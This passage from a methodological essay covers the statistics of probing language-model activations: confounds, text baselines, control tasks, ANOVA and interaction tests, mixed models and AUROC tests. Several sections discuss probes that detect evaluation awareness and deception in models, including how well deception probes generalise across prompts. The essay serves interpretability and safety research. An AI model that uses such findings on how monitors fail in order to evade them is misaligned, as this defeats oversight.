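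### Regressing out the format

Subtracting the effect of format from the activations is a shortcut that avoids the work of building crossed prompts. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* on a different question, whether Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). They used 250 questions of each type, but each type came from a different dataset, with LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction. At layer 32 of 40, a three-way probe on the prompt's last token was 100% accurate in cross-validation, compared with 33.3% by chance.

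They then used a linear regression to predict each activation from the question's dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction from the activation and fitted a new probe on the remainder. This probe was about 33.5% accurate, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

The drop was almost guaranteed, because the dataset labels and the reasoning-type labels coincide. If activations from dataset k have the average μ_k, a regression that includes the dataset will remove roughly μ_k from each of them. The remainder, h − μ_k, averages about zero for every dataset, so a linear probe can barely tell the datasets apart, whatever caused the original differences. If the three sets had been English, French and Chinese texts, the same procedure would have reduced a language probe to about chance too. Sahoo and colleagues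 acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal along with the format, and they suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length.

The case against the original result doesn't depend on the regression. αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, so a probe that used only the number of options could reach about 67% accuracy by identifying all of the αNLI questions and guessing correctly on half of the rest. Without αNLI, a probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so it must have been able to use other differences between the datasets too. A probe would therefore reach 100% here even if the model reasoned the same way about all three. This means the original result isn't evidence for distinct reasoning states, though the regression isn't evidence against them either.

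Sahoo and colleagues also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three reasoning types. The closest description matched the intended type 42.5% of the time, which they call marginally above the 33.3% expected by chance. With several hundred answers, the difference is about five standard errors, so the written reasoning did vary somewhat between datasets, though differences in topic could also explain this. They found no significant effect of steering the model from one type towards another, but they tested this on at most 15 questions.

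### Matching, minimal pairs and held-out templates

Matching on length removes one confound by selecting prompts of similar length. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters, and the ShareGPT messages had a median of 113. She divided the benchmark lengths into 30 ranges and drew equally many ShareGPT messages from each range, which left 1,076 prompts in each set. Length in characters therefore can't explain much of the separation between the matched sets. Every other difference remains, as the 94.5% shows. Matching also makes the ShareGPT set less typical, because unusually long messages are more likely to be chosen.

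Measuring how well length predicts the condition is a weaker check than matching the prompts on length. Suppose every test prompt has 200 to 300 characters, while half of the deployment prompts are shorter than that and half are longer. Length then identifies the condition perfectly, but its AUROC is 0.5, because a random test prompt is longer than a random deployment prompt exactly half the time. A linear probe could still exploit length if the activations had a direction for medium-length prompts. An AUROC of 0.584 for length, as in the SAD comparison, therefore doesn't firmly limit how much length can contribute to the probe's performance.

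Minimal pairs control for much more. Each pair consists of two prompts that are identical apart from the feature under study. For n pairs, the difference-of-means direction is the average difference within pairs:

w = (1/n) · [(h(x₁⁺) − h(x₁⁻)) + … + (h(xₙ⁺) − h(xₙ⁻))]

Anything that adds the same vector to both activations in a pair cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This removes most effects of topic, length and layout, but not effects that depend on the feature itself. It also doesn't remove the effects of the words that differ between the two prompts. Heidari and colleagues used pairs that contrast "an AI evaluator" with "a real user", and such pairs can't separate the idea of being evaluated from the word "evaluator". Adding pairs that describe the same situation in other words would help.

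Training a probe on minimal pairs also does not control for differences between the test prompts. Heidari and colleagues tested their probe on 100 WildChat messages and 100 questions from MASK, a benchmark of honesty. The two sets differ in topic, style and format. If the direction learned from the pairs aligns with any of those differences, the AUROC will be above 0.5 for that reason. A stricter test would use minimal pairs for both training and testing, with new wordings in the test set.

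Experimenters can fit a probe on some templates (the fixed wordings into which they insert different content) and test it on others. This guards against a probe that has only learned to recognise individual wordings. Jayabahu's probe for honest and deceptive instructions, for example, did clearly worse when both the wordings and the game rounds were new. But held-out templates help only if the templates vary in the features that might be confounds. If all the evaluation templates offer options A to D, the probe can still use that cue on the held-out ones.

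### What the text already gives away

A text-only baseline is a classifier that receives the prompt's words or surface features but no activations. It should be the same type of classifier as the probe, with the same penalty search, training prompts and test prompts. A common version is a logistic regression on the number of times each word occurs in a prompt.

For the "AI evaluator" and "real user" pairs, this word-count baseline would be perfect, since a single word distinguishes the two conditions. A perfect probe on the same prompts would therefore not be evidence that the activations encode anything beyond the presence of that word. If the probe clearly beats the baseline, some property that differs between the conditions is easier to read from the activations than from the word counts. That property could still be a confound, such as word order or layout, which word counts ignore.

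The gap between word counts and activations is clearest for labels that depend on combinations of words. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, describes an example with negated adjectives. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. A word-count classifier adds a weight for each word to a constant b, so it would need

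- W + b > 0 for "wonderful"
- T + N + b > 0 for "not terrible"
- T + b < 0 for "terrible"
- W + N + b < 0 for "not wonderful"

where W, T and N are the weights of "wonderful", "terrible" and "not". Adding the first two lines gives W + T + N + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives W + T + N + 2b < 0. No weights can satisfy both. The word-count baseline was at chance, as this predicts, while a probe on Gemma 3 1B classified all 64 held-out prompts correctly at layer 8.

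A probe at the embedding layer uses the vectors that the model looks up for each token, before any layer has processed them. When these vectors are averaged over tokens, the probe resembles a word-count classifier, except that similar words have similar vectors. Leung fitted such a probe on prompts with some positive and negative adjectives, and it correctly classified all 48 test prompts, which used different adjectives. A word-count classifier would have had no weights for the new adjectives, so the embedding probe detects information in the text that word counts miss. For negated adjectives, accuracy was 0.500 at the embedding layer and rose to 1.000 over the next eight layers. These results come from small, artificial datasets and one small model, but they show that the same final accuracy can come from the input vectors or from processing by the layers.

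Probing the embedding at the last token is not a useful control if all prompts end in the same way, because the embedding there is identical for every prompt and the probe must be at chance. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, accuracy at the last token was near chance in the early layers and rose to 100% by layer 32. This rise doesn't show that the later layers had identified the type of reasoning, because it would also occur if attention had only copied information about the dataset from earlier positions. The average embedding of the whole prompt is therefore a better baseline for a probe on the last token.

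### A smaller model that reads the same prompts

Some labels describe the model's own behaviour, which allows a different kind of baseline. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models requests with a mildly objectionable framing, such as a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 of 100 requests and responded to the other 42 mostly by asking for clarification. A logistic regression probe on the last prompt token predicted, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866, whether the model would answer.

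The requests that led to clarifying questions might simply have been more ambiguous. To check this, Jalal-Kamali ran the same requests through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and fitted an identical probe on its activations. The small model had not written any of the responses, so its activations could only reflect the requests. The probe still reached 0.72 in predicting what the large model would do, so much of the original accuracy could be obtained from a much weaker model's activations.

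The remaining gap of about 0.15 could reflect something about the response the large model is about to give. As Jalal-Kamali notes, it could also reflect that the large model understands the request better than the small one does. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 with 100 requests, and because the comparison uses the large model's best layer but the small model's deepest layer tested. A model similar in size to the large one that responds differently to the same requests would be a better comparison.

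The small-model baseline is less informative for a condition probe. If the label is a property of the prompt, such as whether it is in benchmark format, any competent model can represent it, so it is not surprising for a small model to match the large one.

Jalal-Kamali went on to change the activations directly. The experiment took the difference of means between the two kinds of request at layer 40, scaled it to length one and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token. The typical activation at that layer had a length of about 12. On 50 requests not used to find the direction, the share of clarifying responses changed as follows:

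| Multiple added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying responses | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

A second intervention removed the direction v at all 80 layers by replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v. Clarifying responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves of the data were swapped. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 clarifying responses, though it changed the wording of most responses. Jalal-Kamali reports no random-direction control for the experiment that added multiples of the direction, the largest of which were about as long as the activation itself.

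These results are good evidence that the direction affects whether the model asks for clarification, but intervening on it doesn't settle whether it represents ambiguity in the request or a decision about the response. If it represents ambiguity, pushing along it would make the activations for a clear request resemble those for an ambiguous one, so we would still expect the model to ask more questions.

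### Random directions

Comparing w with a random direction tests whether the separation depends on the particular w that the experimenter found. In a space with thousands of dimensions, w can easily pass this test even if it reflects only a difference in format. Suppose that two sets of 8,192-dimensional activations differ only because of format, that their averages are 10 standard deviations apart, and that the spread is equal in all directions. The difference-of-means direction separates them almost perfectly. The cosine of the angle between that direction and a random one is typically about 1/√8192, or 0.011, so the gap along the random direction is only about 0.11 standard deviations. By the earlier formula, the AUROC is then about 0.53.

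The fitted direction separates the prompts much better than the random one, even though it detects only format. Heidari and colleagues also compared their probes with random directions, and they take the result as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness. The result does show that arbitrary directions don't separate the prompts as well. Directions fitted for some other property, such as the true/false probe with an AUROC of 0.795, are a more demanding comparison.

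### Control tasks and selectivity

The controls so far concern what the prompts contain. A separate worry is that the probe learns the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this. A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but each type of input gets a random output and keeps it throughout. They defined selectivity as

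selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, where a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb, to each word in a sentence. In the control task, every occurrence of a given word has the same randomly chosen tag. A probe can do well at this only by identifying words and memorising their tags. On activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

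| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang favour the linear probe here because the neural network scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task and was much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change the conclusion drawn from comparing sets of activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from word identities being easier to read there, rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

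A control task gives every example of a word or template the same random label, so memorising those labels helps the probe on held-out examples. Shuffling the label of every prompt instead leaves held-out accuracy at about chance however well the probe memorises, as with the coin-toss labels earlier.

The equivalent for prompt conditions would assign a random label to each template. Suppose a study has two conditions with ten templates each, and the held-out prompts come from the same 20 templates. If a probe gets 98% accuracy on the real labels and 95% on the random ones, its selectivity is 3 points. Selectivity this low should be common, because a linear probe can fit practically any labels for only 20 template averages in 4,096 dimensions. It will then also classify the held-out prompts correctly if prompts from the same template lie close together. Holding out whole templates avoids the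 problem, since random labels for the training templates can't be used to predict the labels of new ones.

### Is a simple probe the right choice?

Selectivity rewards probes that can't memorise much, which tends to favour simple ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues objected that simplicity is the wrong criterion. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. If a probe's expected log loss on new data is L bits, then

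information in the activation ≥ entropy of the label − L

where entropy is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activation. For two equally common conditions it is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.4 bits shows that the activation has at least 0.6 bits of information about the condition. If a neural network reduces the loss to 0.1 bits, it shows at least 0.9. The second bound is closer to the truth, so on this view one should use whichever probe predicts best, however complex it is.

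Pimentel and colleagues' objection is sound if the aim is to measure information, but that is rarely the aim when comparing prompt conditions. Activations can't contain more information about the condition than the prompt does, and if they preserve the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues' result implies, they contain exactly as much. A perfect estimate would then be the same at every layer that preserves the prompt. Researchers who use linear probes are asking how easily a weighted sum can recover the label, so the restriction to linear probes is part of their question. The objection does rule out reading a linear probe's failure as a lack of information.

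Control tasks may not measure the probe alone, because accuracy on them can also depend on the model. Hewitt and Liang held that only the probe could learn a control task, because the model can't represent the random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by giving the same part-of-speech control task to probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If the task measured only the probe, the two accuracies should have been about equal. A linear probe got 48.75% on the trained model and 35.76% on the random one, and a small neural network got 69.58% and 45.71%.

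The likely reason is that a probe has to identify a word before it can recall the word's random label, and trained activations make words easier to identify. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, which can reverse a ranking of probes by how much they learn by themselves. Li and colleagues also tested a method that adds learned vectors to the model's input and reads the label from its next-token prediction. It had the lowest selectivity on trained GPT-2, at 19.80 points against 40.81 for the linear probe, which suggests that it learns a lot by itself. But it learned the least by itself when measured by accuracy on the real task using GPT-2 with random weights. It got 13.14% there, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe got 38.84%.

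When probes are refitted in each prompt condition, selectivity may be higher in one condition because the property is easier to read there, or because individual words or templates are harder to identify. Reporting the real and control accuracies separately for each condition shows which of the two changed, whereas their difference alone does not.

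## Analysis of variance on probe scores

Probe scores vary between prompts even within one condition, so the average scores of two conditions will almost never be equal. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. With a frozen probe, it can test whether the scores shift between conditions or whether the gap between two classes changes. Testing for a shift when the research question is about discriminability can lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

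### The F ratio

Take k groups of n prompts each, and suppose that scores have the same variance σ² in every group. Even if the groups have equal true means, their averages will differ by chance, because an average of n independent scores has a variance of σ²/n. Multiplying the variance of the k averages by n therefore gives an estimate of σ², as long as the true means are equal. The spread of the scores around their own group's average also gives an estimate of σ², and this one is valid whether or not the means are equal. F is the ratio of the two estimates:

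F = [n · Σ(group average − overall average)² / (k − 1)] / [Σ(score − own group's average)² / (N − k)]

The numerator sums over the groups, and the denominator sums over all N = k·n prompts. The divisors k − 1 and N − k are the degrees of freedom, the number of deviations in each sum that can vary independently. If the true means are equal, F is close to 1 on average. Differences between the true means increase only the numerator. For two groups of 100 prompts each, chance alone gives an F above 3.89 5% of the time.

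The scores have to come from held-out prompts, since on a probe's own training prompts even coin-toss labels could give a huge F.

### Label, condition and interaction

A two-way ANOVA splits each score into parts:

score = overall mean + label effect + condition effect + label×condition + noise

The label effect is the gap between the classes, averaged over conditions. The condition effect is the shift between conditions, averaged over classes. The interaction, label×condition, is whatever remains of the four cell means once both of these are accounted for. With two labels and two conditions it is proportional to δ_A − δ_B, where δ_A and δ_B are the gaps between the class means in each condition. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* calls this a "difference of differences". Each of the four cell averages has a variance of σ²/n, so δ_A − δ_B has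 a variance of 4σ²/n, and

F for the interaction = (δ_A − δ_B)² / (4σ²/n)

with the noise variance estimated from the spread inside the cells.

The table gives two invented cases, each with 50 independent prompts per cell and a standard deviation of exactly 1 for the scores in every cell.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class means in A | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Class means in B | 1 and 3 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
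| AUROC in A | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AUROC in B | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| One-way F for condition | 25 | 0 |
| Two-way F for condition | 50 | 0 |
| Two-way F for label | 200 | 112.5 |
| F for the interaction | 0 | 12.5 |

In case 1, condition B adds 1 to every score. The condition averages are 1 and 2, so the numerator of the one-way F is 100 · (0.5² + 0.5²) = 50. The denominator is 2, because the one-way analysis ignores the label and so includes the gap between the classes in the noise within each condition. F is 25 and p is about 0.000001, yet the probe separates the classes equally well in A and B. The two-way analysis removes the gap between the classes from the noise, which raises the F for condition to 50, and the interaction between condition and label is zero.

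In case 2, the gap falls from 2 to 1 while the average stays at 1, so the one-way F is zero. The interaction F is 1² / (4/50) = 12.5, with a p-value of about 0.0005. A researcher who used a one-way ANOVA on condition to look for lost discriminability would miss this loss, and would mistake a harmless shift in the average for one.

Biologists make a similar mistake. *Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility* gives the example of aspirin and heart disease. A significant main effect of sex shows only that heart disease is more common in one sex, but researchers often misread it as evidence that aspirin works differently in men and women. Only a significant interaction between sex and treatment would show that.

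Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. The difference between two gaps has twice the standard error of their average, so detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes about four times as many prompts. In simulations from *Unbalanced 2 x 2 Factorial Designs and the Interaction Effect*, ANOVA detected each of two main effects in about 59% of balanced datasets when there was no interaction. When an interaction of the same size was added, ANOVA detected it in only 20% of balanced datasets and 18% of datasets with unequal cell sizes. Cell sizes are often unequal when the label is whether the model answered correctly, because most prompts then fall into one class.

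### When the spread changes too

The interaction test compares the gap between class means across conditions, whereas AUROC depends on the size of that gap relative to the spread of scores within each class. If the class means are 0 and 2 in both conditions but the standard deviation is 1 in A and 2 in B, AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76 and the interaction F is zero. If condition B instead doubles every score's distance from the centre, giving class means of −1 and 3 and a standard deviation of 2, AUROC stays at 0.92 and the interaction F is 20.

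This can easily happen with real prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) points out that the formula linking the gap to AUROC assumes equal covariances in the two classes, which multiple-choice and free-form prompts don't have. It therefore helps to report the standard deviations in each cell, and to compare the AUROCs directly if they differ much.

Two logistic regressions fitted on different prompts will usually have weights of different sizes, which puts their raw scores on different scales. Doubling w, for example, doubles the gap in scores without changing the AUROC. ANOVA on raw scores therefore suits a frozen probe, but comparisons between refitted probes should use AUROC.

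### "Significant in A, not in B"

Researchers often take a shortcut and test each condition separately. If the probe beats chance significantly in condition A but not in condition B, they conclude that discriminability differs.

The statistician Andrew Gelman gave a counterexample in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant (p = 0.012). Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which is not significant. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is about one standard error from zero. Gelman and Hal Stern made this point the title of a 2006 article, "The Difference Between 'Significant' and 'Not Significant' is not Itself Statistically Significant".

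A probe's score can differ significantly from chance in one condition but not in another, even when the two scores don't differ significantly from each other. Suppose the AUROC is 0.62 in condition A and 0.57 in condition B, each with a standard error of 0.05 and measured on separate prompts. The p-values against chance are about 0.02 for A and 0.16 for B. The AUROC difference of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.07, which gives p = 0.48.

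This also matters for p-values that are not close to 0.05. In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = 0.2, which almost everyone would dismiss, with p = 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. These correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference would again be only about 1.1 times its own standard error.

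Two significant results don't show that the conditions are alike, either. In case 2, the gap is 10 standard errors from zero in A and 5 in B, so both tests are highly significant even though discriminability is lower in B.

The error is widespread in other fields. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found that in 111 of 200 articles, researchers tested the effect separately in each sex and treated the differing p-values as evidence of a sex difference. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who needed an interaction test ran one only 29% of the time.

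### What counts as one observation

The F of 12.5 in case 2 depends on having 50 independent prompts per cell. Counting each prompt's score ten times would leave all the averages unchanged and multiply F by about ten. Several common ways of collecting scores come close to this kind of duplication.

Running the same prompt again adds no new observations, because a forward pass has no random step and repeating it gives the same activations apart from rounding. The same problem can arise with output accuracy. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) asked four models 570 exam questions in seven tones, from sycophantic to threatening, and ran everything ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all ten runs, with an accuracy of 88.25% for a neutral tone and 87.72% for a polite one. An ANOVA that treated its runs as observations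 would find no variation within groups, so F would be infinite even though the two tones differed by only three questions. The observations here are the 570 questions, regardless of the number of runs.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of a probe's accuracy over five cross-validation folds, as many studies do. These numbers are useful as a description, but the five accuracies are not five independent experiments, because any two of the probes share three quarters of their training prompts, and each fold's test prompts are used to train the other four probes.

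If the accuracies from five folds have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the true variance of their average is proportional to (1 + 4ρ)/5, while the estimate from their spread is proportional to (1 − ρ)/5. With ρ = 0.3, the true variance is about three times the estimate. Repeating cross-validation with a hundred different splits makes the underestimate worse, because the apparent standard error keeps shrinking even though no prompts are added. A better approach is to fit the probe on one set of prompts, freeze it, and run the ANOVA on its scores for another set. The result then applies to that particular probe.

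A prompt's scores at different layers aren't independent, because most of what is in the residual stream at layer 20 is still there at layer 21. Scoring 100 prompts at 32 layers gives 3,200 scores, but the sample size is still 100 prompts.

How the analysis treats templates can matter more than any of the above. Suppose a study uses ten test-like and ten deployment-like templates, with 100 prompts from each. The average score differs by 0.2 between the conditions, prompts within a template have a standard deviation of 1, and the true template means within each condition have a standard deviation of 0.5. F is about 16 with prompts as observations, but about 0.8 with the 20 template averages as observations. Two random sets of ten templates could easily differ by 0.2 even if the condition had no effect, so a claim about test-like prompts in general should be tested with templates as the observations.

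### The same items in every condition

Many studies put the same items, such as 50 questions, into every condition. A question that scores high in one condition then tends to score high in the others. Repeated-measures ANOVA uses this by removing each item's own average before estimating the noise. For two conditions,

F = n · (average difference within items)² / (variance of those differences)

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each condition, each item's two scores correlate at 0.9, and condition B raises scores by 0.3 on average. An ANOVA that treats the 100 scores as independent gives F = 2.25 and p = 0.14. The differences within items have a variance of only 0.2, so the repeated-measures F is 22.5.

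The researcher can also test the interaction using one number per item. If each item supplies both classes, such as a question followed once by a correct and once by a wrong answer, the number is the gap between the item's two class scores in A minus the same gap in B, and the researcher tests whether its average across items is zero. If each item belongs to one class, the number is its score in B minus its score in A, and a one-way ANOVA tests whether this change differs between the classes. Neither test works if an item's label depends on the condition, as when a model answers a question correctly in A and wrongly in B.

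With three or more conditions, repeated-measures ANOVA also assumes sphericity, meaning that the differences between every pair of conditions have the same variance. Suppose A and B are near-paraphrases and C is worded very differently. If scores have a variance of 1 in each condition, and correlate at 0.9 between A and B but at 0.5 between C and either of them, the difference between A and B has a variance of 0.2, while the other two differences have a variance of 1. The usual F threshold is then too lenient.

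The Greenhouse–Geisser correction multiplies both degrees of freedom by a number ε, which is 1 if sphericity holds and lower if it doesn't. Here ε is about 0.65. With 50 items, this raises the F needed for p < 0.05 from about 3.1 to about 3.6. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) applied the correction only when its data violated sphericity. Always applying it is simpler and changes the result little when sphericity holds, because ε will then be near 1. With two conditions there is only one difference, so sphericity can't fail.

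If the differences are far from bell-shaped, the Friedman test can replace the analysis of variance. It ranks the conditions within each item and tests whether their average ranks differ. *Framing Matters* (2026) used it, along with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, because the shifts it measured under different framings had heavy tails. It also used Wilcoxon tests to check whether these shifts were larger than zero, and every framing gave p < 0.001. But the shifts are distances, which can't be negative, so a test against zero is bound to be significant if the framing changes anything at all. Comparing them with the distances produced by a rewording that keeps the same meaning would be more informative.

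### Mixed models

Repeated-measures ANOVA needs a complete grid in which every item has a score in every condition. A mixed model can handle missing cells, and it can include several kinds of grouping at once. For a frozen probe it might be

score = label + condition + label×condition + item + template + noise

where the first three terms are fixed effects, which the study wants to estimate. The item and template terms are random effects. The model treats the items and templates as samples from larger populations and estimates how much they vary. If a template can also change the gap between the classes, the model needs a random effect for that as well, or the test of the interaction will be too lenient.

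*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias language models' judgements, fitted random effects for item and model. Items accounted for 6.6% of the variance and models for 2.6%. Even a small share can matter when many scores come from the same item. If items account for 6.6% of the variance, the average of 20 scores from one item has about 2.3 times the variance it would have if the scores were independent (1 + 19 × 0.066).

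Ignoring the items can make a test too lenient or too strict, depending on the design. If each item appears in only one condition, differences between items look like differences between conditions, and F is too high. If every item appears in all conditions, the differences between items cancel out when conditions are compared but still inflate the noise, and F is too low, as in the example with 2.25 and 22.5.

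Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used a mixed model to relate language models' ratings of their own states to probe scores. They had eight language models hold ten-turn conversations on the same 100 topics, asked at every turn for a rating such as "how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9", and compared it with the score from a probe for the same state. Because the 8,000 responses are far from independent, the mixed model included a random effect for each topic, shared across the language models, and a random starting level and drift over turns for each conversation. With these effects included, happiness ratings were positively associated with the probe score taken before the question in all eight language models, but ratings of the other three states showed no consistent association with their probe scores.

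### Published ANOVAs on probe performance

The observations in an ANOVA can also be whole probes, with accuracy or AUROC as the outcome. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used probes that predict which of two words or numbers a model treats as more positive. The probes were fitted on three datasets (actions, emotions and numbers) for 13 language models from six families. In a two-way ANOVA on accuracy, dataset had a significant effect (p < 0.01), as did the interaction between dataset and family (p < 0.05), but family by itself did not.

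Probes on the three CodeLLaMA models averaged about 90% accuracy on numbers, 84% on emotions and 81% on actions. Probes on the three LLaMA-2 models averaged about 80%, 96% and 87%. The interaction reflects CodeLLaMA's clear lead on numbers and LLaMA-2's on the other two datasets. The main effect of family doesn't show this pattern because it compares only the averages over all three datasets, which are close, at 85% and 88%.

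The p-values are less reliable than the averages. There are only 39 accuracies, and an ordinary two-way ANOVA treats them as independent even though each language model supplies three. One of the six families contains a single model. Family is also confounded with label type, because the probes for three families were trained on the models' own answers and the others on human judgements, although Tang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two types.

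In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive system prompts, the set of facts that the model recited, the layer and the choice of tokens. They used ANOVA to calculate the share of variance in AUROC that each factor explained, which is the factor's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. They repeated this on Llama-3.3-70B.

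| Factor | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts used in training | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The results were similar in both models, so the effect of the prompts is hard to dismiss. However, each factor's share of the variance depends on which options the experimenters compared. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 new pairs of prompts, some of them deliberately about non-deceptive behaviour, but on Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31. Including the earliest layers would probably have raised the share due to layer. The 2,000 probes also share a model and test data, so they describe this set of options well but aren't 2,000 independent tests.

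Their later results suggest an interaction between prompt and dataset that the table leaves out. On one set of lies told under pressure, prompts about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, from 0.374 with the default prompts. On a dataset where the model was explicitly told to lie, the best specialised prompts raised it only from 0.984 to 0.985. Across ten datasets, the best single pair of prompts improved the average AUROC by 0.032, while using the best specialised pair for each dataset improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 is an upper estimate because they picked those pairs using the same results.

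### How much depends on the wording

Noël applied the same kind of analysis to evaluation awareness, this time treating the wordings as a random sample. The experiment crossed six ways of telling a model that it is being evaluated with six ways of telling it that it is in ordinary use, always around identical task text. Each of the 36 combinations gave a difference-of-means direction for each of four Qwen2.5 models. Noël tested the directions on 400 SAD prompts and recorded the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. (Word counts alone separate these prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high score wouldn't show that the direction detects evaluation.)

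Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in probe scores. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items, meaning that the ranking of the models changed with the wording. The correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.99 to 0.94. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends with model size, and both results fall within this range.

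Noël then estimated how reliably the scores would rank the models if a study averaged over k wordings and n blocks of test items:

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_res/(k·n))

where V_m is the variance between models, V_mw and V_mi are the variances of the interactions of model with wording and of model with items, and V_res is the remaining variance. With one wording, the reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

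The 36 combinations reuse the same six evaluation texts and six deployment texts, so they aren't independent wordings. An analysis that treated them as independent put the reliability of the full design at 0.629, but the correct figure was 0.257. The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from four models in one family. Reliability with one wording was also low in two other families, and ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across all three.

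These results concern comparisons between models, but they matter for prompt conditions too. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with nearly 1 for directions from the same wording and different items. A study with one test-like wording and one deployment-like wording can use its items to show that these two texts differ, but not how much of the difference is due to the idea of being tested.

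### Tests for accuracy and AUROC

ANOVA on scores isn't suitable for every outcome. If the outcome is whether the probe classified each item correctly, and the same items appear in all k conditions, Cochran's Q is the usual choice. With G for the number of correct items in a condition and L for the number of conditions in which an item is correct,

Q = (k − 1) · [k·ΣG² − (ΣG)²] / [k·ΣL − ΣL²]

To test for a difference among k conditions, the researcher compares Cochran's Q with a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Items that are correct in every condition or in none add nothing to the denominator of Q. With two conditions, the test reduces to McNemar's test. If 12 items are correct only in A and 4 only in B, Q is (12 − 4)²/16 = 4 and p is about 0.046, however many other items there are. Because Q uses accuracy at a threshold, a uniform shift in the probe scores can make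 it significant.

DeLong's test compares AUROCs. For each positive example, it computes the share of negative examples that score lower, and for each negative example, the share of positive examples that score higher. The mean of each set of shares is the AUROC. To get the AUROC's squared standard error, the test divides the variance of each set by the number of shares in that set and adds the two results. For the twelve prompts in the first worked example, with an AUROC of 0.875, the standard error is 0.11. When two AUROCs come from the same items, the test also uses the covariance between their shares.

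In case 2, the AUROCs differ by 0.16, or roughly three standard errors (SE about 0.054). In the interaction test, the difference is 3.5 standard errors. DeLong's test is slightly less sensitive here, but changes of scale don't affect it. It treats the probes as fixed, so it omits the variation from refitting them on other prompts.

A paired bootstrap is more flexible. The researcher draws a sample of the original size from the items at random with replacement, keeps all of an item's scores together, and recomputes the difference in AUROC. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. This also works when an item changes class between conditions. To include variation from training, the researcher can refit the probes each time, keeping copies of an item together as in cross-validation.

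If the items come in groups, the bootstrap has to resample whole groups. Martorell and Bianchi resampled topics when they measured how much a rating question about feelings moves the probe score. They compared the score at the start of the model's answer to that question with the score at the start of its reply to the ordinary next message. The median size of the difference was 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response moved the scores just as much, so the large and highly significant shift wasn't evidence that asking about feelings had a special effect.

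Both DeLong's test and the bootstrap fail when an AUROC is exactly 1. Every resample of perfectly separated scores is also perfectly separated, so the estimated standard error is zero, even with only ten prompts.

MANOVA, which extends ANOVA to several outcomes at once, might seem to avoid the need for a probe, since it could compare whole activations. A common version computes

Λ = det(W) / det(W + B)

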